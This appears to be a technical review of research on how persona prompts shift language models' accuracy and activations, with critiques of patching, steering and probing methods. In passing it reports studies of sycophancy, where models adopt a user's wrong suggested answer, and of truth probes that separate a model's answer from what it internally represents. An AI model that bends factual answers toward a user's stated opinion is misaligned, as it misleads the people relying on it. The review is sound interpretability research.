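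### Changes that an accuracy score can hide

A persona can lower a score without affecting what the model can recall. In Kang and colleagues' study, refusals accounted for most of the drop in GPT-3.5's score when it was given the persona of an artist. When Hu and colleagues told a model that it was a safety monitor, it refused 70.9 per cent of a set of attempts to get around its safety training, up from 53.2 per cent. On a knowledge test, extra refusals would count as wrong answers. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used text patterns to find the answer in each response, so a persona that changes how the model phrases its answer could also lower the score.

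Gains and losses can also cancel. Suppose that a persona corrects 60 of 1,000 answers and spoils 50 others. Accuracy rises by 1 point, although at least 110 answers have changed. If $g$ is the number of answers gained, $l$ the number lost and $n$ the number of questions, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{g - l}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{g + l}}{n}$$

where the standard error is the one we would expect if gains and losses were equally likely. Here it is about 1 point, so the improvement could easily be chance. An internal shift that had something to do with these changes might correlate with the 110 changed answers but not with the net gain of 10.

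In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) measured how stable a persona's answers are. They gave five Llama and Qwen models 41 personas and about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They used 48 settings, covering every combination of four wordings of the persona instruction, four of the task, and three temperatures, which control how randomly the model picks its next token.

For a given persona, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy differed by only 1.0 point on average between two settings. But of the questions it answered correctly in at least one setting, it answered only 42 per cent correctly in all 48 settings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.0 points and 22 per cent.

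This is a very strict measure of stability. A model that answers a question correctly 98 per cent of the time has only a 38 per cent chance of getting it right in all 48 independent attempts, so the low percentages don't mean that the model's knowledge of most questions is unreliable. The best and worst personas for a task also changed with the setting, and the wording of the task mattered more than the temperature. This is a practical problem because a study that uses only one wording could easily attribute a difference to a persona when that difference disappears under another wording.

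### New neurons and agreement with human raters

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* comes closest to directly testing whether larger internal shifts go with larger changes in the quality of answers. Kamruzzaman and colleagues had five models rate texts for toxicity, sentiment, politeness or offensiveness, or name the emotion in a description of an event. The persona prompts asked how a person with particular attributes, such as a certain age, gender or race, would rate the text. The researchers measured how well the models' ratings agreed with those of human raters whose attributes were known, rather than factual accuracy.

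For the four rating tasks, they measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of texts that the model rates $i$ and the human rates $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two sets of ratings were unrelated. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement. The emotions have no natural order, so the team used plain accuracy for them.

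Some effects on agreement were large. On toxicity, Qwen2.5-7B's agreement rose from 0.157 to 0.294 when the prompt gave the rater's age, sexual orientation and view of religion's importance. On emotions, giving the rater's age raised Mistral-7B's agreement from 48.3 to 61.1 per cent, while giving the field of study lowered Gemma3-12B's from 72.6 to 41.8 per cent. Refusals had little effect, as they were at most about 4 per cent and the team excluded them.

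Kamruzzaman and colleagues tried every combination of attributes, up to 511 for sentiment, and the full set was never the best, although the best of hundreds of combinations will look good partly by luck. But on toxicity, the full set did significantly worse than no persona only in DeepSeek-R1-7B, and it did significantly better in Qwen.

They used prompts with one persona attribute at a time. For each attribute, they measured the internal shift as the share of neurons selected with the persona that were not selected without it. They then calculated how this share correlated with agreement across the attributes.

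| Model | Toxicity (8 attributes) | Sentiment (9) | Politeness (5) | Offensiveness (5) | Emotion (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −0.22 | −0.89 | −0.82 | −0.78 | −0.98 |
| Llama | 0.74 | −0.66 | 0.05 | −0.12 | −0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.77 | −0.61 | 0.12 | 0.43 | −0.32 |
| DeepSeek | 0.71 | −0.05 | −0.49 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Mistral | 0.66 | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

There is no consistent relationship. Six of the 25 correlations are statistically significant: two are positive (Llama and Qwen on toxicity) and four are negative (Gemma and Mistral on sentiment, Gemma and Llama on emotion). With only five attributes, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 in size to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With so few attributes, even a strong correlation can depend on one or two of them. In the published figures for toxicity, leaving out sexual orientation reduces Mistral's correlation from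 0.66 to about 0.23, and leaving out both sexual orientation and religion reduces Qwen's from 0.77 to about 0.37.

Gemma's result on emotions is much more solid, since the attributes with more new neurons almost always had lower accuracy. But all seven attributes brought in many new neurons. When the prompt gave the rater's age, 57 per cent of the selected neurons were new, and accuracy fell by only 4 points. When it gave the field of study, 70 per cent were new, and accuracy fell by 31 points. Much of the change in neurons therefore seems to have little to do with accuracy. Some of it probably comes from the different instruction, since the prompts without a persona asked for a rating, while the prompts with a persona asked how someone else would rate the text.

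The changes in answers may also cause the changes in neurons. The team recorded neurons at the answer tokens, and writing "guilt" instead of "shame" is enough to change which neurons are recorded there. An attribute that changes more answers would then show more new neurons even if those neurons did not cause the changes in answers.

More changed answers can mean either higher or lower accuracy. Suppose that a persona changes a share $c$ of all answers. Of these, a share $a$ were right before, and each of the others has a probability $q$ of becoming right. The change in accuracy is then

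$$c\,\big((1-a)\,q - a\big)$$

Accuracy falls if more than half of the changed answers were right before. Gemma had the highest accuracy on emotions without a persona, so most of its changed answers may have been right before. This could explain why more new neurons went with lower accuracy. The same explanation fits the sentiment results, where DeepSeek had the lowest agreement without a persona and was the only model without a clearly negative correlation. It doesn't fit the politeness results, where Mistral had the highest agreement without a persona but a positive correlation.

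Kamruzzaman and colleagues have a different explanation. They argue that new neurons go with better agreement only when an attribute is coherent, meaning that words predict the human ratings in similar ways across its groups of raters. To measure coherence, they trained a classifier for each attribute to predict the ratings from the words in a text, with separate word weights for each group, and compared those weights. But the importance of religion, one of their two main examples, has a coherence of almost exactly zero on toxicity. On emotions, country and field of study are more coherent than age, yet they lower Gemma's agreement with the human ratings far more.

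Between 68 and 80 per cent of DeepSeek's selected neurons were new, compared with 29 to 46 per cent of Qwen's, but no single attribute significantly improved DeepSeek's agreement on any task. The researchers call this the "high-volume paradox". Their tables contain two exceptions to the broader pattern. Gemma had slightly more new neurons than DeepSeek when the prompt gave the field of study (69.6 against 68.9 per cent). On sentiment, a combination of five attributes raised DeepSeek's agreement from 0.265 to 0.291. This increase was significant by their test, but the combination was the best of hundreds.

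DeepSeek trained this model on written-out reasoning. If the model wrote out its reasoning before giving its ratings, its responses with and without a persona would differ in many more words than if it gave only a short label. That could account for many of the new neurons.

The selected neurons appear to affect the ratings. When the researchers switched off the ten most active neurons per layer in Llama-3.2-3B, agreement fell significantly, while accuracy on science questions hardly changed. But some of these neurons were also active without a persona, so the test can't show what the neurons active only with a persona contributed. The researchers describe their neuron results as correlational.

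### Empathy scores and a measured direction

Counting neurons ignores the direction of a shift. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead looked for movement along a direction they had linked to the behaviour they were studying. They examined how versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters replied to people seeking emotional support. Automatic classifiers scored each reply from 0 to 2 on three aspects of empathy: acknowledging feelings, showing understanding of the situation, and inviting the person to say more.

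The researchers found a direction for acknowledging feelings by averaging the activations for 100 replies that did so and for 100 that did not, then subtracting the second average from the first. Adding this direction to the residual stream at layer 15 raised the score in all three models, and subtracting it lowered the score. The researchers then gave the models ten personas, including a cynical person, an engineer and a psychotherapist, and compared each with the prompt "You are a person".

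The cynical persona lowered the score by up to 0.74, but no persona changed the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the direction by more than 0.055. If we looked only at this direction, we might conclude that the personas had barely affected the model's internal processing.

A change of 0.055 is hard to judge on its own. If a persona moves the activation vector by a tenth of its length, the cosine can change by at most about 0.1, even if the whole movement is along the measured direction. Ha and colleagues therefore also calculated what share of the movement lay within the space spanned by the directions for all three aspects. If $\Delta$ is the average shift that a persona causes and $\mathbf{P}$ projects a vector onto that space, the share is

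$$\frac{\|\mathbf{P}\Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

On average, the three empathy directions captured 2.6 to 3.1 per cent of the squared movement, depending on the model. That is a small share, but far more than the roughly 0.07 per cent that three random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would capture.

Some of that movement probably comes from the different words in the replies, because the activations are averaged over each reply's tokens. The rest may include changes that make a reply more or less empathic in other ways. A persona could therefore have a substantial effect on a behaviour even if it causes only a small shift along a direction that can influence that behaviour. The scores come from classifiers, not people seeking support.

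### Close choices and clear ones

Whether an internal shift changes a model's answer depends on how far that answer's score was ahead of the next one. If the model gives "Dublin" a score of 2.1 and "Cork" a score of 2.0, a persona that reduces Dublin's lead by 0.15 changes the answer to "Cork". If the scores are 6 and 1, a persona can reduce the lead by 3 and the answer is still "Dublin". Considering only these two answers, Dublin's probability falls from 52 to 49 per cent in the first case and from 99 to 88 per cent in the second.

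The direction of the shift matters too. Let $m$ be Dublin's lead over Cork and $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ the change in the last vector before the model calculates its scores. Leaving out the final normalisation, the lead changes by

$$\Delta m = \Delta\mathbf{h} \cdot (\mathbf{u}_{\text{Dublin}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{Cork}})$$

and the answer changes to "Cork" if $m + \Delta m$ is below zero. Any part of the shift at right angles to $\mathbf{u}_{\text{Dublin}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{Cork}}$ has no effect on this choice. The table shows three invented cases in which that difference has length 1.

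| Scores before | Length of the shift | Change in Dublin's lead | Lead after the shift | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.15 | −0.05 | Cork |
| 6 and 1 | 10 | −3 | 2 | Dublin |
| 2.1 and 2.0 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | Dublin |

The smallest shift is the only one that changes the answer. In earlier layers, the size of a shift predicts whether the answer changes even less well, because later layers can cancel or amplify the shift.

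The same reasoning applies to accuracy over a whole test. Let $m$ now be the right answer's lead over its strongest rival, which is negative when the model is wrong. Suppose one question in ten has a lead between 0 and 1, one in ten has a lead between −1 and 0, and the leads are evenly spread within each range. Persona A raises the lead by 0.5 on a random half of the questions and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half. This changes 2.5 per cent of all answers from wrong to right and another 2.5 per cent from right to wrong, so accuracy stays the same. Persona B lowers the lead by only 0.1 on every question, but this changes 1 per cent of all answers from right to wrong, so accuracy falls by 1 percentage point.

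Persona A changes the leads five times as much and affects five times as many answers, yet only Persona B lowers accuracy. For small shifts that are unrelated to the original leads, the change in accuracy is roughly

$$\rho \times \text{average of } \Delta m$$

where $\rho$ is the density of questions with leads near zero, 0.1 per unit in this example. A distance between activations has no sign, so it can't distinguish a persona that helps from one that hurts. It also can't reveal how many questions were close.

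Larger models may have been more stable in Guerra-Solano and Li's tests partly because they made fewer close choices. Llama-3.2-1B was only 35 per cent accurate on average, and of the questions it answered correctly in at least one of the 48 settings, it answered almost none correctly in all of them. A model that is close to guessing probably often finds its top answer only slightly more likely than the next, so even a minor change of wording could change its choice. The letter probabilities that Hu and colleagues computed would allow a direct check, because they show how far apart the top two letters were without a persona.

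## Do the internal shifts cause the differences in accuracy?

A persona can change both a model's activations and its accuracy without the first change causing the second. The correlations between the two are too weak and inconsistent to show whether the activation changes affect accuracy, so researchers have to change some activations while keeping the prompt the same and see whether the answers change. They usually do this with activation patching.

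### Patching in both directions

*PatchLens* (2026) explains the method to non-experts with an example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and token with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now leans towards "Paris", that activation carries enough information to shift the answer.

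Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly with a plain prompt and 62 per cent of the same questions correctly with a persona. To test whether a set of neurons contributes to the drop, we can run the model with the persona but give those neurons the activations they had on the same question in the plain run. If accuracy rises to 67 per cent, restoring the set recovers 5 of the 8 lost points. We can attribute all 5 points to these particular neurons only if restoring random sets of the same size recovers nothing. If random sets raise accuracy to 64 per cent, 2 of the 5 points don't depend on which neurons we chose.

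We can also patch in the other direction, keeping the plain prompt and giving the set its persona activations.

| Prompt | Source of the set's activations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain run | 70% |
| Persona | Persona run | 62% |
| Persona | Plain run | 67% |
| Plain | Persona run | 68% |

Restoring the set under the persona raises accuracy by 5 points, while disrupting it under the plain prompt lowers accuracy by only 2. Both figures can be right if the set's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. For example, the model might lose 2 points whenever the set has its persona activations, 3 points whenever the rest of the network is in its persona state, and another 3 points only when both are true. Disrupting the set under the plain prompt would then lower accuracy by only the first 2 points, while restoring it under the persona would recover those 2 and the 3 that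 require both conditions.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call this discrepancy an interaction. If $Y(c, s)$ is the result with prompt $c$ and the set's activations from run $s$, the interaction is

$$Y(\text{plain}, \text{plain}) - Y(\text{persona}, \text{plain}) - Y(\text{plain}, \text{persona}) + Y(\text{persona}, \text{persona})$$

which here is 70 − 67 − 68 + 62 = −3. A negative interaction means that the set and the rest of the network can partly stand in for each other. A positive one means that the model needs both.

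The choice of direction can matter a great deal. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by their importance in each direction. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On a task about years, where the prompts differed more, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. They also proved that the size of the interaction is limited by how far the patched component moves, how far everything else moves, and how nonlinearly the later layers respond. Replacing "good student" with "bad student" should therefore give similar results in both directions, but adding a long character description may not.

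Counting right answers creates further interactions. If "Dublin" leads by 1.0, and changes in the set and in the rest of the network each lower that lead by 0.6, either change alone leaves the answer right. Both together make it wrong, even though their effects on the lead add up. A study should therefore report the right answer's lead as well as the accuracy.

We also can't test neurons one at a time and add up the results. In the models that Yavuz tested on two-step questions, the effect of a group of neurons was on average about 80 per cent of the sum of their individual effects. The discrepancy can be much larger. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched GPT-2 small on a task that involves picking the right one of two names, patching all 144 attention heads did less damage than patching only the 26 known to perform the task.

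### Direct and indirect effects

Patching a neuron can affect the answer directly and indirectly. Suppose we change a neuron's activation at the last prompt token from its persona value to its plain value. The direct effect is the change in the neuron's own contribution to Dublin's lead over Cork. But later layers also take the stream as input, so the patch can change their contributions too. If the direct effect is 0.2 and the lead rises by 1.0, the remaining 0.8 is the indirect effect. A neuron that signals "the answer is a capital" could act mostly indirectly, by activating later neurons that increase Dublin's lead. At any earlier token, a neuron's direct effect is zero, because the model computes the next token only from the vector at the last token.

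Mediation analysis, the branch of causal statistics behind patching, uses the terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" differently. The indirect effect is everything that passes through the chosen set of neurons, including through later layers, and the direct effect is everything that reaches the answer by other routes. A set can therefore mediate a persona's whole effect even if it influences the output only through later layers.

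### One word in the system prompt

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, by Ansh Poonia and Maeghal Jain, is the study that applies patching most directly to personas and factual questions. They gave small Llama and Qwen models the MMLU questions with system prompts such as "You are a good student". They varied only one word, using 16 options: four racial or national identities, four colours, four compliments such as "bright" and four insults such as "dull". They compared these prompts with a standard "helpful assistant" prompt. Each prompt ended just before the answer letter, so the model had to choose only one token.

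The persona had a tiny effect. In Llama 3.2 1B, the right answer's probability was on average 0.27 percentage points lower with the insults than with the compliments. The difference is statistically clear because the study compares the same questions many times.

Accuracy barely differed either. Based on the published counts, Llama answered 7,106 of the 14,042 questions correctly as a good student and 7,079 as a bad one. The gap of 27 questions is 0.19 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.16. But 517 questions were answered correctly under only one of the two prompts, 272 under "good" and 245 under "bad". Switching between two insults, "dumb" and "bad", changed almost as many answers between right and wrong (492), so much of the change has little to do with whether the persona is supposed to be clever.

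Poonia and Jain patched whole feed-forward blocks and whole attention layers for ten pairs of identities. They measured how much a patch raised the right answer's logit compared with the average logit of the four options:

$$\Delta_r = \big(l_{\text{correct}}^{\text{patched}} - l_{\text{correct}}^{\text{persona}}\big) - \big(\bar{l}^{\text{ patched}} - \bar{l}^{\text{ persona}}\big)$$

In Llama 3.2 1B, patching feed-forward blocks 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 had consistently large effects. Patching the first feed-forward block at the persona word alone had almost as much effect as patching it at every token. The larger Llama model gave similar results, while Qwen also had strong effects in its 18th feed-forward block and first attention layer. Only the last feed-forward blocks had any direct effect on the output, so the early ones must affect it through later layers.

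Another test in Llama 3.2 1B supports this account. Some middle-layer heads gave extra attention to words for racial identities. When the researchers replaced the early blocks' activations with those from a persona such as "good student", these heads gave much less attention to the persona word, even when only the activations at that word were replaced. Together, the results suggest that early blocks process the word's meaning and middle attention layers carry it to later tokens.

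### Questions chosen because the answer changed

For each pair of personas, Poonia and Jain patched activations only on questions that the model answered correctly with the first persona and wrongly with the second. For "good" and "bad", they patched activations from the good student's run into the bad student's run on the 272 questions that only the good student got right. This selection gives them a clear target, but it also biases the experiment toward one result, because anything that makes the second run more like the first should favour the right answer.

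They did not patch the 245 questions on which only the bad student was right. The same patch would presumably have made many of those answers wrong. A perfect patch applied to all the questions would correct 272 answers and make 245 wrong, for a net gain of 27.

This weakens the paper's inference that the patched components had introduced a bias that hampers reasoning. The inference rests on the finding that activations from the "helpful assistant" run improved the answers of the Asian and White students, but the patched questions were selected so that the assistant had been right and the student wrong. Over the whole test, only the assistant was right on 262 questions and only the Asian student on 227. For the White student, the numbers were 300 and 246. The gap for the White student is more than twice its standard error, so there may be a small loss to explain, but the patched questions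 greatly exaggerate it.

The selected questions are also probably ones where the model scores the two letters almost equally, so any disturbance can change its answer. Suppose the wrong letter leads by 0.05, and a patch from an irrelevant prompt shifts the lead by a uniformly random amount between −0.2 and 0.2. The patch would correct three in eight of these answers. The researchers also report how many answers each patch corrected, and chance corrections like these would inflate that number. The average of $\Delta_r$ is a better measure here because random shifts would tend to cancel out, but the study doesn't compare the results with those from patching in activations from an unrelated prompt.

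The first block's result is also weaker evidence about neurons than it seems. The two prompts are identical before the persona word, apart from an occasional "an" instead of "a". When the researchers copy the first block's output at the persona word, the only traces of the original persona left there are the word's initial vector and what the first attention step added. Copying the initial vector as well would come very close to typing the other word. The patch therefore nearly replaces "bad" with "good", and the model unsurprisingly answers much like a good student.

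The study supports the claim that, on these selected questions, the early processing of the persona word causally affects the model's answer through the middle attention layers. It doesn't identify particular neurons, because it patched whole blocks. It also doesn't show whether the persona changes the model's recall of facts or only its choice between two answer letters that were almost equally likely.

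### Taking the persona out of one vector

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, looked at a later point in the process, where the model has read the prompt and starts to answer. The experiment compares four prompts. For example, they might ask a thoughtful person to give advice, Yoda to give advice, a thoughtful person to write a haiku about Monday mornings, and Yoda to write the haiku. With $B$ for the baseline persona or task, $X$ for the new persona and $Y$ for the new task, the effects on a vector $\mathbf{h}$ in the residual stream are

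$$\Delta_X = \mathbf{h}_{XB} - \mathbf{h}_{BB}, \qquad \Delta_Y = \mathbf{h}_{BY} - \mathbf{h}_{BB}$$

If persona and task combine by addition, $\mathbf{h}_{BB} + \Delta_X + \Delta_Y$ should be a good substitute for the real vector $\mathbf{h}_{XY}$. Xu made this substitution at the last prompt token and the first two answer tokens, then measured the KL divergence over ten tokens between the model's predictions with and without the substitution.

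The substitute worked well in the earlier layers. In Gemma-2-2B, with short personas, the median divergence at the last prompt token was 0.0004 at layer 6 but rose to 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. With eight longer personas and six tasks, the median was 0.229 at layer 14. Replacing the long persona with "a thoughtful person" instead gave a median divergence of 3.05 on half of these combinations. Two Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

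A low divergence can mean that the substitute is accurate or that the model hardly depends on that vector, since the layers after layer 6 can still get the persona from the prompt through attention. In a second test, which helps tell these explanations apart, Xu counted how many of 24 outputs contained at least one word typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for an engineer.

| Condition | Outputs with a persona word |
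|---|---|
| Full prompt, no intervention | 66.7% (16 of 24) |
| Sum of the effects substituted at layer 14 | 58.3% (14 of 24) |
| Persona effect subtracted at layer 14 | 62.5% (15 of 24) |
| No persona text | 4.2% (1 of 24) |

If the persona words depended on this vector, subtracting the persona effect from it should have removed them, but almost all of them remained. The 58.3 per cent therefore can't show that the sum preserved the persona. Xu similarly concludes from the subtraction that the model keeps going back to the persona text while it writes.

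Replacing the persona text with a calculated vector also failed. Xu changed the persona in the prompt to "a thoughtful person" and inserted the calculated vector at the last prompt token. This reduced the median divergence from the real persona's output only from 3.05 to 2.84. Even the true vector from the full prompt reduced it only to 2.64. Inserting calculated vectors at three to nine layers gave values between 2.81 and 3.04.

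These interventions show that the persona's effect on a longer text does not mainly pass through one vector at the end of the prompt. They don't test neurons, and they don't test accuracy either, because the tasks were giving advice, reviewing plans and writing, which have no single right answer.

When a model answers with a single letter, everything that affects the letter has to reach the last prompt token by the final layer. Copying in that token's whole final-layer vector from the plain run would therefore always restore the plain answer, so this patch can't show how the persona changed the answer. Experiments that patch earlier layers or only a small part of the vector are more informative.

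For longer answers, researchers can instead change what the attention heads read. As a model writes, it stores keys and values for every earlier token, which determine how much weight the heads give each token and what they copy from it. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) replaces this whole store with one from a run with another persona. Because this also brings in the words written under that persona, the study added a control in which the two stores follow exactly the same words and differ only in the system prompt. It found that a shift in the internal state towards a persona and the expression of that persona in the output do not always occur together. Researchers therefore still need to test the output when an intervention succeeds by an internal measure.

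### Doctors and medical exams

*Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (Liang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) examined small internal units and tested personas on questions with right answers. Models answered medical exam questions as a medical student, a surgeon, an expert doctor and other clinicians. Their accuracy mostly stayed within 2 points of their score with a neutral instruction or an irrelevant one such as "This is a sentence." On one exam, Qwen2.5-72B scored highest when answering as a medical student.

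For each role, one study found the units whose average activation differed most from the neutral prompt and set them to zero. The paper calls these units neurons, but they are entries of the vector that each layer outputs, so each combines contributions from many neurons. If a role had its own pathway, removing its units should lower accuracy more for that role than for the others. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing a role's own units lowered accuracy on one exam by 5.1 points for the resident, 6.0 for the medical student and 4.6 for the Chinese doctor. Removing one role's units while the model played another role lowered accuracy by about as much.

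Liang and colleagues conclude that the roles change style but not reasoning. Their accuracy results fit this, but the removal test is weak evidence for it. Large entries tend to have large differences, so the method may have selected nearly the same few entries for every role, and removing them would then reduce accuracy by the same amount whatever the role. Setting an entry to zero also tests whether the model needs that entry at all, not whether the role's change to it affects the answer. And since the roles hardly changed accuracy, there was almost no effect for any entry to mediate.

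The numbers also need checking. A preliminary table lists an accuracy drop of 0.460 on the same exam with the main experiment's settings, roughly ten times the drop in the main results. If the table instead lists the accuracy that remained, then removing more units often raised accuracy, which contradicts the description in the text.

*Steering at the Source* found a clearer separation between style and accuracy in attention heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing a few of the heads that drive persona expression sharply weakened the persona's traits but left the MMLU score stable. Zeroing random heads did not weaken the traits. The persona heads are therefore necessary for the style but apparently not for answering factual questions. Testing whether they also cause a persona's effect on accuracy would require removing them under a persona that changes accuracy.

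### Contexts that change more answers

A user's wrong opinion can lower accuracy much more than most personas do, which gives researchers a larger effect to trace. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to MMLU questions, and seven models chose the suggested answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, come close to the experiment that we would want for a persona. They used science and medicine questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly on its own and wrongly after a user's opinion. They then patched activations at the last token from the plain run into the run with the opinion. If $m$ is the right letter's lead over the suggested one, the share recovered is

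$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{opinion}}}{m_{\text{plain}} - m_{\text{opinion}}}$$

They also needed to separate heads that carry the opinion from heads that just help to output a letter. So they wrote a version of each question that had no opinion but swapped the labels of two options, which changed the correct letter. From layer 17 onwards, patching affected both comparisons, and heads that mattered in one usually mattered in the other. But some earlier heads mattered only when there was an opinion, and the opinion's influence was present at the last token from about layer 12.

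Switching off a small number of these early heads removed most of the agreement with the user and barely lowered accuracy when the user gave no opinion. In Mistral and Gemma models, the signal involved more heads. The result also held in other prompt formats. Eight of the ten most important early heads in Llama were the same when questions had no answer letters, and eight were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words.

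This is good causal evidence that certain heads carry a context's influence on factual answers. But Chen and colleagues used only questions where the opinion had changed the model's answer, and for each one they chose the wrong option with the strongest effect, so we can't infer from it what share of the overall loss in accuracy these heads explain. They also didn't look for neurons that have this effect. A persona may work differently because it doesn't suggest an answer. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", which doesn't suggest one either, only four of the top ten heads were the same as with the opinion.

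Researchers can avoid selecting questions by their outcome. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) studied models that see answers from several other agents, which may be wrong. It applied patching to all 400 questions in every condition and measured the average change in the correct answer's probability. When all the other agents were correct, the change was close to zero, as expected if there was no harm to undo.

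### Controls for the source of an activation

Comparing with random neurons is necessary, but it can't show whether an effect depends on the content of the copied activations, so Yavuz also copied activations from an unrelated question. Copying 12 selected neurons from the intended question reduced the right answer's lead by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size, depending on the model, which was enough to put another answer ahead. Copying the same neurons from an unrelated question still reduced the lead by 0.85 to 0.92 times. So about half of the effect came from disturbing important neurons and did not require the right content.

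*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used similar controls for physics problems in which a distracting cue made a Qwen model less confident. Switching off four heads in layer 16 reversed the loss of confidence, and one of them accounted for almost all of the effect. Accuracy on 40 other groups of problems changed only from 70.0 to 71.3 per cent, so the intervention had not simply damaged the model. The study then replaced the main head's activations with those from problems that contained the cue but weren't sensitive to it. This produced about a third of the effect, so roughly two thirds was attributable to the problems' sensitivity to the cue.

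Comparing strongly changed layers with weakly changed ones is a less useful control. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, tested 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They took the five layers that a system prompt changed most and replaced their activations with those from a run without the prompt. They did the same for the five layers it changed least. In 16 models, replacing activations in the most-changed layers had the larger effect on how much of the output looked like code. But replacing an activation with a nearly identical one has little effect, so we would expect this result even if the prompt's influence didn't depend much on the most-changed layers. The test also used only ten coding requests and didn't measure whether the answers were correct.

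Individual neurons can be tested on questions with right answers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* also tested the neurons shared by its three question formats. In the later feed-forward blocks, it either held all other neurons at their average activations or removed only the shared ones. For addition and subtraction, about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough for nearly full performance, and removing shared neurons harmed performance far more than removing random ones, so the formats rely on common neurons. A study would have to patch activations between formats to explain why a model is more accurate in one than in another.

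### An experiment that would show mediation

A convincing experiment needs a persona that reliably changes accuracy. The accuracy losses that Hu and colleagues found on MMLU are a possible starting point, but researchers would first have to confirm them with several wordings and with free-form answers, since some of the losses may come from how the model chooses between answer letters. The comparison prompt should be a similar sentence with the same number of tokens, such as "You are a person", so that the question's tokens are at the same positions in both runs.

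The researchers should split the questions in half and use one half to choose the neurons. A practical score estimates how much restoring neuron $k$ would raise the right answer's lead $m$:

$$(a_k^{\text{plain}} - a_k^{\text{persona}}) \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_k}$$

They then keep the set fixed and test it on every question in the other half, including questions where the persona helped or made no difference. The patch should cover the question's tokens and the last prompt token but leave out the persona's tokens, because patching those could have the same effect as swapping the persona. The table continues the invented example, but "plain" now means the matched sentence.

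| Prompt | Neurons patched | Source of the activations | Result if the chosen neurons mediate 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | None | – | 62% |
| Persona | Chosen set | Plain run, same question | 67% |
| Persona | Random sets | Plain run, same question | About 62% |
| Persona | Chosen set | Reworded persona, same question | About 62% |
| Plain | Chosen set | Persona run, same question | Below 70%, unless other neurons make up for it |

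The random sets should match the chosen one in the number of neurons per layer and in how far the patch moves their activations. Otherwise, the chosen set may have a larger effect only because patching it changes more. The researchers should also check that copying a run's own activations back into it changes nothing, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) did when studying instructions to avoid a word. That study also patched both failed and successful runs.

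With 7,000 test questions, a 5-point gain would be easy to distinguish from chance, since the standard error would be about 0.4 points if the patch changed one answer in ten between right and wrong. The researchers should still report how many answers the patch corrected and how many it made wrong, because a set that undoes the persona's effect should also reverse the persona's improvements.

To learn what kind of information the neurons carry, the researchers could give the chosen set plain-prompt activations from a different question. If accuracy again rises to 67 per cent, the neurons mediate the persona's effect but carry a general signal, perhaps one that affects how the model answers any exam question. If accuracy rises only when the activations come from the same question, the persona has changed how the model processes that specific question. Even then, the neurons might handle the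 answer letters rather than the fact, so the researchers would need to repeat the patch with free-form answers.

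## When the context changes the answer, is the original answer still inside the model?

Suppose a model answers "Dublin" to a plain question but "Cork" after a misleading text. The text may have disrupted recall, so that the attention heads at the last token never extracted "Dublin" from the information early layers added at the token "Ireland". Or the model may have recalled "Dublin" as usual, and later layers then made "Cork" the more likely output. We can't tell which happened from the answer alone. Similarly, when GPT-3.5 declined to answer physics questions while playing an artist, we can't tell from the refusal whether it had retrieved the answers first.

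The final logits give some evidence of whether the original answer is still inside the model. Suppose that without the text, "Dublin" has a logit of 6, "Cork" has 2, and other cities average 0. If the text puts "Cork" ahead by raising it to 7, "Dublin" is still far above the average city. The text could also put "Cork" ahead by the same margin by lowering "Dublin" to 1, in which case "Dublin" has lost most of its lead over the average city. But the final logits can't show whether the model recalled a fact in its middle layers that later layers suppressed, so researchers use probes to examine the middle layers.

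### Training a probe in one context and testing it in another

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's activations. To build a truth probe, researchers give the model statements that they know to be true or false and record the residual stream $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer and token. They then fit a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b)$$

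matches the labels as well as possible, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

Because a model's answers are mostly true in ordinary contexts, a probe that detects the truth and a probe that detects what the model is about to say will make nearly the same predictions there. To tell them apart, researchers train the probe where the model answers truthfully, then test it, without retraining, where the model answers falsely. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true item above a random false one. On questions where the truth and the model's answer disagree, a score near 1 means the probe follows the truth, a score near 0 means it follows the answer, and a score of 0.5 means it follows neither.

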